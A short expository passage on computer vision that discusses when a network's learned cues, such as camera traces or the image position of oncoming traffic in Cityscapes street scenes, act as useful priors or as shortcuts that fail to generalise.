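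Whether a cue should be removed depends on what the network is used for, as well as where it is used. Sensitivity to camera traces can mislead a network about an object's class, but Stojnić and colleagues point out that it also partly explains why some encoders are good at detecting generated images.

In street scenes, the same rule about position could be a prior in one country and a shortcut in another. The Cityscapes images come from Germany, where people drive on the right, so oncoming traffic appears on the left of the image. A network that treated the left side as evidence of oncoming traffic would do well on German test images, but the rule would fail in Britain, where oncoming traffic appears on the right.
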